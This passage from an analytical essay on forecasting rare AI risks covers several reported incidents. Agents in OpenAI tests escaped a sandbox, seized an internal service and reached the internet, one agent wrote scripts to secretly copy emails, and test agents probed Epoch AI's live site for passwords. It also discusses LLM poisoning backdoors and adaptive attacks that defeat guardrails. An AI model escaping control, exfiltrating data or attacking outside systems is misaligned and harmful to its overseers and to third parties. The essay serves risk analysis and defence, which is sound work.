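The remaining explanation is that people knew of the risk and judged it too small to act on, which fits the staff who ran the tests. OpenAI used a sandbox because it had considered that agents might make unauthorised connections. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' access and made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again by another route.

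This reading seems to fit OpenAI as a whole best, because the decision that mattered most was to restart the tests. Agents had just found a way out that nobody knew about, and doubting that the repairs had closed every other one would have been enough for the responders to decide differently, even without foreseeing a message board with 1,200 users. "Negligible" may be too strong, since the repairs show that the responders took the danger seriously, but they seem to have believed that they had dealt with it.

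### How much of this is hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. The table encourages this bias by leaving out everything that happened at OpenAI between May and July that did not lead to the break-in. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received in those months. If 1 such alert in 50 comes before a break-in at another company, staff who let a test continue after an alert will be right 49 times out of 50.

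OpenAI found some of the signs only afterwards, when it reviewed millions of transcripts. In its report, it identifies only three occasions when people noticed something at the time: around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Apparently nobody noticed the attempt of 8 May, which now looks like the start of these events.

Public warnings were also too common to help anyone foresee this particular break-in. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counts reported incidents in which AI systems escape their operators' control. According to the Hindustan Times, the count reached 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, after an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Anyone who followed all these reports would have expected more incidents but had no particular reason to watch Hugging Face.

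These points are a better defence of doing nothing in May than of restarting the tests in July. An agent leaving a note is an ambiguous sign, but by 5 July OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had taken over one of the company's own systems. Waiting longer would have delayed some test results, a small loss compared with even a few per cent chance of another escape. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

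### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes, since people find it easier to explain an event than to predict one. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) recalls that the official commission on September 11 blamed a "failure of imagination". Pre-mortems try to correct this fault, but a well-explained disaster can start to seem likely just because it is easy to picture.

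In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a major AI-assisted terrorist attack, defined as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The paper lists current threats and the weak points of the most advanced models, then works through probable scenarios. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds to define a critical incident or risk.

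Casper thinks the type of harm and the attackers' tools are fairly easy to predict. The harm will probably come through biology, chemistry or computer networks, and the attackers will probably use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter. The timing is much less certain. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and says that something will happen eventually.

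He thinks an open-weight model may match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open-weight models have stayed about six months behind the best commercial ones. That would make those abilities available to attackers, but he doesn't predict how many would use them.

The break-in at Hugging Face would not count as an event of this kind, however much damage it had done, because nobody intended it. The pre-mortem does cover the public reaction, which most forecasts leave out. Casper hopes it will lead to a better-informed debate after an attack, so that governments can prevent a second one. Mueller and Stewart, who criticize overreaction, would presumably approve.

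Other researchers expect AI to change terrorism more slowly. In July 2026, CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicted that the effect would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with terrorists adopting AI tools as these become part of everyday software. Broekaret and Clarke, who studied how the Islamic State adopts technology, also call for a sober view, but they advise counterterrorism agencies to watch for black swans and open-source models. A slow general trend does not rule out one extreme attack, so these papers disagree with the Belfer Center less than their tone suggests.

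### Six to twelve months

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the public anger that would follow an AI disaster, according to an October 2026 Axios report that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Axios that a major event would come within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

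This has serious gaps as a forecast. The insiders are anonymous, Axios does not say how many there are, and "major event" has no threshold. They are worth listening to because they know more than outsiders about what unreleased models can do. But according to the same report, their companies hope to shape the laws that would follow a disaster, so the insiders have a stake in the subject.

People often mix up this forecast with one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in September that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. In an article on 12 October, Anthropic described unstoppable AI that copies itself across the internet as only months away, according to ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“.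 Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*.

Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's scenario of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. He could be right even if a smaller attack shuts down a few banks.

A survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe. The respondents put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities cause one by 2030 at 12%, rising to more than 20% without efforts to reduce the risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

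| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Agents become capable of taking over the internet | March to September 2027 | None given ("could") |
| Insiders quoted by Axios | A "major event" | April to October 2027 | None given ("will") |
| Casper | A terrorist attack with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Credible risk within two years or less | None given |
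| 272 researchers | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2030 | 12% |

The researchers and the insiders may not disagree, even though the researchers sound far calmer. A 12% chance by 2030 comes to about 3% a year. If the damage from AI incidents followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, as Maillart and Sornette found for stolen records, events above $1 billion would be about 25 times as common as events above $100 billion. There would then be about three events above $1 billion every four years, and a little over a 50% chance of at least one in the next twelve months. Nobody knows the real exponent for damage done by AI, so this probability is only an illustration. But it shows that a forecast that doesn't state a damage threshold can't be compared with any other.

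### The autumn of 2026

In November 2026 several large American computer systems failed within a few days. A Microsoft outage began on 12 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase reported delayed transactions on 16 November. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence had caused the failures, although he said he was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks.

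The causes found so far for the Microsoft outage and the US flight grounding are ordinary. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. A routine change in traffic exposed the defect while 14% of the company's server capacity was already unavailable. The FAA found that its old telecommunications equipment had become unstable under excessive traffic, and it is examining newly installed routers. The agency's head reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related". These findings are preliminary, and AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that Senator Jack Reed has called for an independent investigation of the grounding.

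The suspicion is the sort of mistake Mueller and Stewart describe, and a forecast as vague as the insiders' makes that mistake easier to make. The grounding led to about 12,500 cancelled flights in a day, so if investigators had never found a cause, many people would have counted it as the disaster the insiders had forecast.

According to published accounts, no AI agent acting on its own had caused harm near the Belfer Center's thresholds by late November. The events involving agents were much smaller. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

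Another incident more closely resembled the July break-in. The research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents handle tasks with no solution by asking them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and telling them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of these agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test in question, for administrators' passwords and private records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI could not confirm this. Trajectory Labs had deliberately combined two of the three ingredients on OpenAI's list, impossible tasks and persistence, and the agents again targeted an organisation that had not agreed to take part.

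## Whether studying attacks leaves fewer surprises

Researchers study attacks so that defenders will know about them before criminals use them. If this works, surprises should become rarer as the research accumulates. Ordinary software has the longest record to check, because people have searched it for flaws for decades. The record for machine learning is shorter, and defenders have often had to relearn the same lessons.

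### From unimagined to expected

The argument for studying attacks is that defenders can test for an attack once somebody has described it. Jin and Lee make this argument in a footnote to a paper on AI safety, writing that many black swans become "merely rare events once partially understood". Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, also describe how researchers were astonished to find that tiny changes to a picture could fool an image classifier. Attacks with physical objects and backdoors followed, and each seemed unlikely or impractical until a paper demonstrated it.

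By 2019 engineers were using this research in their daily work. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) counted more than 200 papers from the previous two years on attacks and sorted the known failures into 17 kinds, 11 deliberate and 6 accidental. The list included poisoned training data and backdoors. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, used the list to give all its machine learning engineers threats to check for before releasing a system.

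The list also included reward hacking, in which a system exploits the difference between the reward it receives and what its makers wanted. That covers agents that cheat on a test, so the list could have helped someone foresee part of the July 2026 break-in. But it had no entry for agents that find one another and cooperate, or for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model later reads. The entries closest to prompt injection concern queries that the attacker sends to the model directly.

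The main objection is that attackers can read the research too. If they always chose attacks that defenders had not studied, research would change which attacks came as a surprise without making surprises rarer.

### The chance of meeting a new kind of attack

The missing mass is the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing devised a simple formula for estimating it during his wartime work on German codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published the formula in 1953.

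Suppose a company has recorded 400 attacks and sorted them into kinds, 12 of which occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations = 12 / 400 = 3%

After the 400 attacks are randomly shuffled, the last one is of a new kind only if none of the other 399 is of the same kind. That is true of 12 of the attacks, so the last one has a 12 in 400 chance of being of a new kind. The 401st attack has almost the same chance, which is why this method works.

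The algebra gives the same result. If kind i has probability p_i, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n observations is the sum of n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all kinds. Dividing by n gives the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations. The company can therefore estimate the missing mass without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

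The estimate depends on how the company sorts its attacks. If it treated every attack as its own kind, the missing mass would be 100%. If it put them all under "cyberattack", the missing mass would be zero. The estimate also doesn't measure damage, so the next new kind of attack could be a nuisance or a catastrophe.

The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the method to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018). In fuzzing, a tester runs a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. Once nearly all the inputs produce familiar behaviour, the next one is unlikely to reveal anything new, and the tester can decide whether to stop.

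Many modern fuzzers adapt as they run by varying inputs that produced something new. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that this makes the usual estimates of the remaining risk substantially too low, because the inputs no longer come from a fixed distribution.

Attackers who deliberately avoid known methods cause a much larger error. Suppose one attacker in ten reads the company's list and uses only methods not on it, while the rest behave as before. The share of new attacks is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 3% = 12.7%, more than four times the estimate, although the 400 records have not changed. If every attacker did this, the share would be 100%.

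Most attackers don't need to develop new methods. The group that compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 used stolen credentials, one of the oldest methods. New methods take effort, so attackers mainly have a reason to develop them when the old ones stop working.

Suppose all 400 attacks succeeded in the first year, and the company then learns to block 95% of attacks of known kinds but none of the new ones. If the next year again brings 388 attacks of known kinds and 12 of new kinds, about 19 of the known kinds and all 12 of the new kinds succeed. Successful attacks fall from 400 to 31, but the share that are new rises from 3% to almost 40%. Studying attacks has made the company much safer, even though a far larger share of the successful attacks surprise its security team.

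### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Finding flaws in software should have a more lasting effect, because an attacker cannot use a flaw once everyone has installed the fix. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, doubted this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). If a program contains so many flaws that years of searching remove only a small fraction, fixing one does little to prevent the next attack.

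Rescorla used a US government database of reported flaws to see whether discoveries became rarer as programs aged. He looked at particular versions of four operating systems (Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux) and also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in released software. He mostly chose assumptions that favoured finding an improvement, but still found no clear one. From these data, he could not rule out that the searching had hardly reduced the number of flaws.

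Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter obtained a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by studying a single system in more detail. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, and traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version they studied. People reported these old flaws less and less often over the period, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong.

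But the decline was slow. Half of the reported old flaws survived at least 2.6 years after that first version's release, and the true median must be higher because some old flaws had not yet been found. The other 53 flaws arrived with later code, so developers were adding flaws while others were removing them.

Rescorla and the OpenBSD study disagree less than they seem to, because a decline this slow would be easy to miss in rougher data. Both share the weakness that finding fewer flaws may mean either that fewer are left or that the searchers have run out of flaws their methods can find.

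### The surge of 2026

In 2026, searching for bugs with AI models helped to distinguish between these explanations. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had used fuzzing and regular security reviews for decades. In 2025 it typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month, according to Techzine. Then it began scanning its code with Anthropic's AI models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148 and that an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as serious. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs, which would have taken about 17 months at the 2025 rate.

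If nearly all of the 271 flaws were already there during the first scan, that scan found only 22 of at least 293, or about 1 in 13. Anyone who saw only the earlier reports would have badly underestimated how many flaws remained. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Mozilla infers that other widely used software probably has a "substantial backlog of now-discoverable bugs".

The quality of the findings had also changed. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI-generated bug reports to open-source projects had been known mostly as unwanted slop only a few months earlier. The reports took almost no effort to produce, but maintainers lost time checking plausible but wrong claims.

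Mozilla has seen the models find no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. So the number of flaws was surprising but their kinds were not, and a Good-Turing estimate based on broad kinds would have missed the backlog. Fuzzing had missed it because a fuzzer's inputs, like random queries to a language model, can miss a rare failure, whereas someone who reads the code can go straight to the input that triggers it. In October 2026, Anthropic said that it had checked more than 100 software libraries by mathematical proof and found bugs that had survived trillions of test runs.

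The wider figures come from the CVE list, a public register of software flaws. The table uses the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Month | All published flaws | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 1,839 | 812 |
| October 2023 | 2,672 | 921 |
| October 2024 | 3,548 | 1,636 |
| October 2025 | 4,235 | 1,718 |
| October 2026 | 17,004 | 8,491 |

The surge also exceeded a forecast. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports a mid-year estimate by FIRST, an association of security response teams, of roughly 66,000 flaws for 2026. FIRST had already raised its estimate because of AI. By Epoch AI's count, the total passed 66,000 in September and had reached 100,928 by 21 November.

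It is unclear how much of the rise comes from AI. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck, a security firm, attributed the discovery of 1,061 flaws to people working with AI, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the increase of about 11,300 over the first half of 2025, but finders don't always say which tools they used. Epoch AI (2026) considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise, and adds that more people may have become interested in looking.

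Mozilla reaches the opposite conclusion to Rescorla. It writes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. The national figures show no decline yet, since the first three weeks of November continued at about October's pace. But they are a poor test because they cover all software, old and new, and record when a flaw was published rather than when it was found. A better test would be whether successive scans of Firefox with equally strong models find fewer and fewer old flaws.

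Even that would cover only the old flaws. In the OpenBSD study, new code had introduced more than a third of the flaws, and developers now write much of their new code with AI. Mozilla warns in a footnote that such code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding its bugs could then grow as fast as the tools improve.

So far, the flaws have not led to a matching rise in attacks. NDTV reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers had used 245 flaws in 2025 and 283 by November 2026, although evidence of an attack often appears months later. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 1.3% of the flaws discovered by AI, the same share as for other flaws (The Next Web, 2026). VulnCheck's Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that the evidence favours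 the defenders for now.

Software companies are finding many of the flaws in their own products. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google's staff found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update. But the same article quotes an estimate that attackers now take 24 hours on average to start using a flaw, down from 72 hours the year before.

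### How 250 documents changed an estimate

Studying an attack can also show that it is easier than people thought. Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anybody can post. Researchers who studied how to poison this text had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the attacker would need more documents to poison them, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

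The evidence for this assumption was weak. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2024 that poisoning 0.1% of the text was enough. But they had trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed share of the text was also a fixed number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a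 smaller share of their training data.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares this result with the old assumption, using the average length of the poisoned documents.

| Size of model | Training text | Documents in a 0.1% share | Documents that sufficed |
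|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 |

For the largest model, the old assumption was therefore about 600 times too high. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. When they poisoned fine-tuning data, the result again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

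The study resembles the trials that overturned the belief that natural gas cannot explode in the open. In both cases people had thought of the danger, but the design of earlier experiments had led them to underestimate it. Anyone who had relied on the old assumption had to raise their estimate of the risk, even though the study made no model easier to poison. They would then be less surprised by an attack, although they would have more reason to worry.

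It is less clear how far to raise the estimate. Writing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more harmful backdoor can survive such training, and that it persists more strongly in larger models. However, they set the amount of poison as a share of the text, so they did not test whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough.

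### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

Early studies of defences usually err the other way, making systems look safer than they are. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When attackers adapted to the defence, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12. Two defences that had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones.

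The original tests had mostly replayed old attacks or used general-purpose ones not adapted to the defence. Like forecasts of rare outputs, they relied on future queries resembling the test queries. They failed for much the same reason as the TrojAI detectors did on unfamiliar backdoors.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three earlier rounds of re-testing with similar results, mostly on defences for image classifiers. Researchers evaded all 10 detection methods in the first round, seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference in the second, and all 13 defences in the third. Including the 12 from 2025, they evaded 42 of 44. The researchers chose which defences to test, so this is not the failure rate of defences in general, but it is a good reason to distrust a defence that only its inventors have tested.

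Nasr and colleagues did not need a fundamentally new attack. They write that existing ideas are enough when attackers apply them carefully, and that researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models had overlooked the lessons of the previous decade, so the need for adaptive testing was an unknown known. A list of attack types would not have helped, because the developers already knew the types but had tested against the wrong examples of them.

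Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem continues. *TriShieldRAG* reports the same pattern in layered defences for systems that look up documents before they answer. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes an error that even an adaptive attacker would not expose. With the same attack, prompts and judge, a guardrail (a safeguard placed around a model) had a significant benefit in either three of four test settings or none, depending only on which text filled one of its internal slots during the test.

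Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers in their re-tests plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. A defence that fails their re-tests may still stop attackers who only copy what they find online. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that these guarantees typically cover only very small changes to an input, and that larger changes can still be invisible to people.

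### Whether to publish attacks

Publishing an attack informs attackers as well as defenders. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could encourage people to try poisoning. They published it but released no code or data, and they note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant.

Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a developer's training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. This is plausible, but it makes the finding less important for defenders, who would then gain more from controlling where their data comes from.

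Anthropic's better argument is that the defender moves last against poisoning. A poisoner has to plant the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model, using what is known about the attack after the attacker has committed to a plan. With harmful queries, the attacker moves last, because they can study a released model for as long as they like. But moving last only helps a developer who knows how to find the poison, and the TrojAI results give little confidence that inspecting the trained model will be enough.

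Rescorla compared the harm from reporting a software flaw with the harm from keeping it secret. If a researcher reports the flaw, attackers can use it against everyone who is slow to install the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker may find it independently and use it while nobody has a fix. Suppose reporting would lead to 1,000 break-ins and a secret attack would lead to 20,000. Reporting is then better if the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is above 1,000 / 20,000, or 5%.

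The chance that two groups find the same flaw may be lower when flaws are plentiful and hard to find. AI tools probably raise it, because people who run similar models on the same code are likely to find the same flaws. In October 2026, two groups using AI independently discovered the same serious weakness in PHP, a language that runs tens of millions of web applications. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people had suggested such an attack as early as 2004, but nobody could make it work, so it had long seemed safe to ignore.

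According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, the PHP developers announced the weakness 18 hours before they planned to release a fix, so that website owners could prepare. Somebody accidentally released a video of the attack, and others used AI to work out the details more than 12 hours before the fix was due. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. Sundararajan calls for a review of how researchers disclose flaws.

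The PHP case is a better argument for saying nothing about such a flaw until the fix is ready. It is not a good argument for keeping the flaw secret permanently, since two groups had already found it and a third might have been hostile. Even when a fix is ready, it protects only the devices that install it. NDTV reports that about 41% of Windows desktop web traffic in India in September came from Windows 10, which now receives security fixes only if the user signs up for an extended programme.

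### Learning from failures instead of predicting them

Jin and Lee propose that AI developers should worry less about predicting rare events and build systems that improve when something goes wrong. They call such systems "antifragile," Taleb's word, to distinguish them from robust systems, which withstand a shock, and resilient ones, which recover from it. They want developers to keep exposing systems to rare events under controlled conditions after release, in simulations or on a small scale, where the failures do no lasting harm.

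The proposal comes with a supporting calculation about an agent that misperceives the world and picks the plan that looks best to it. The robustness gap is the real value of the best possible plan minus the real value of the plan the agent picked. Suppose the chosen plan looks worth 100 but is really worth 40. The best plan looks worth 95, and its real value is within 10 of that, so at least 85. The gap is then at least 85 − 40 = 45, and it stays there until the agent corrects its view of the chosen plan. Practising the same plan on familiar cases won't help if those cases never include the events the agent misjudges.

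Jin and Lee also claim that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. This goes too far, because the theorems they cite, from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, prove only that a harmful misperception is possible. The calculation supports the more modest claim that developers should look for evidence of what they have misjudged.

Firefox fits the proposal fairly well, because each bug Mozilla found was a small, private failure and each fix made the browser safer. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is less encouraging. Its staff closed one way out, and the agents found another the day after tests resumed.

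Learning from failures still requires prediction, because somebody has to decide which failures to rehearse. It also requires failures small enough to survive. According to the newsletter Big Technology, the AI industry is waiting for a catastrophe before it takes coordinated action to prevent one. Jin and Lee want to avoid learning that way.

Developers have no earlier examples of some failures to learn from. The makers of the sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor could test it for years on signs obscured by fog, snow and graffiti without ever seeing the fault. Their first evidence of the backdoor might be the attack itself.
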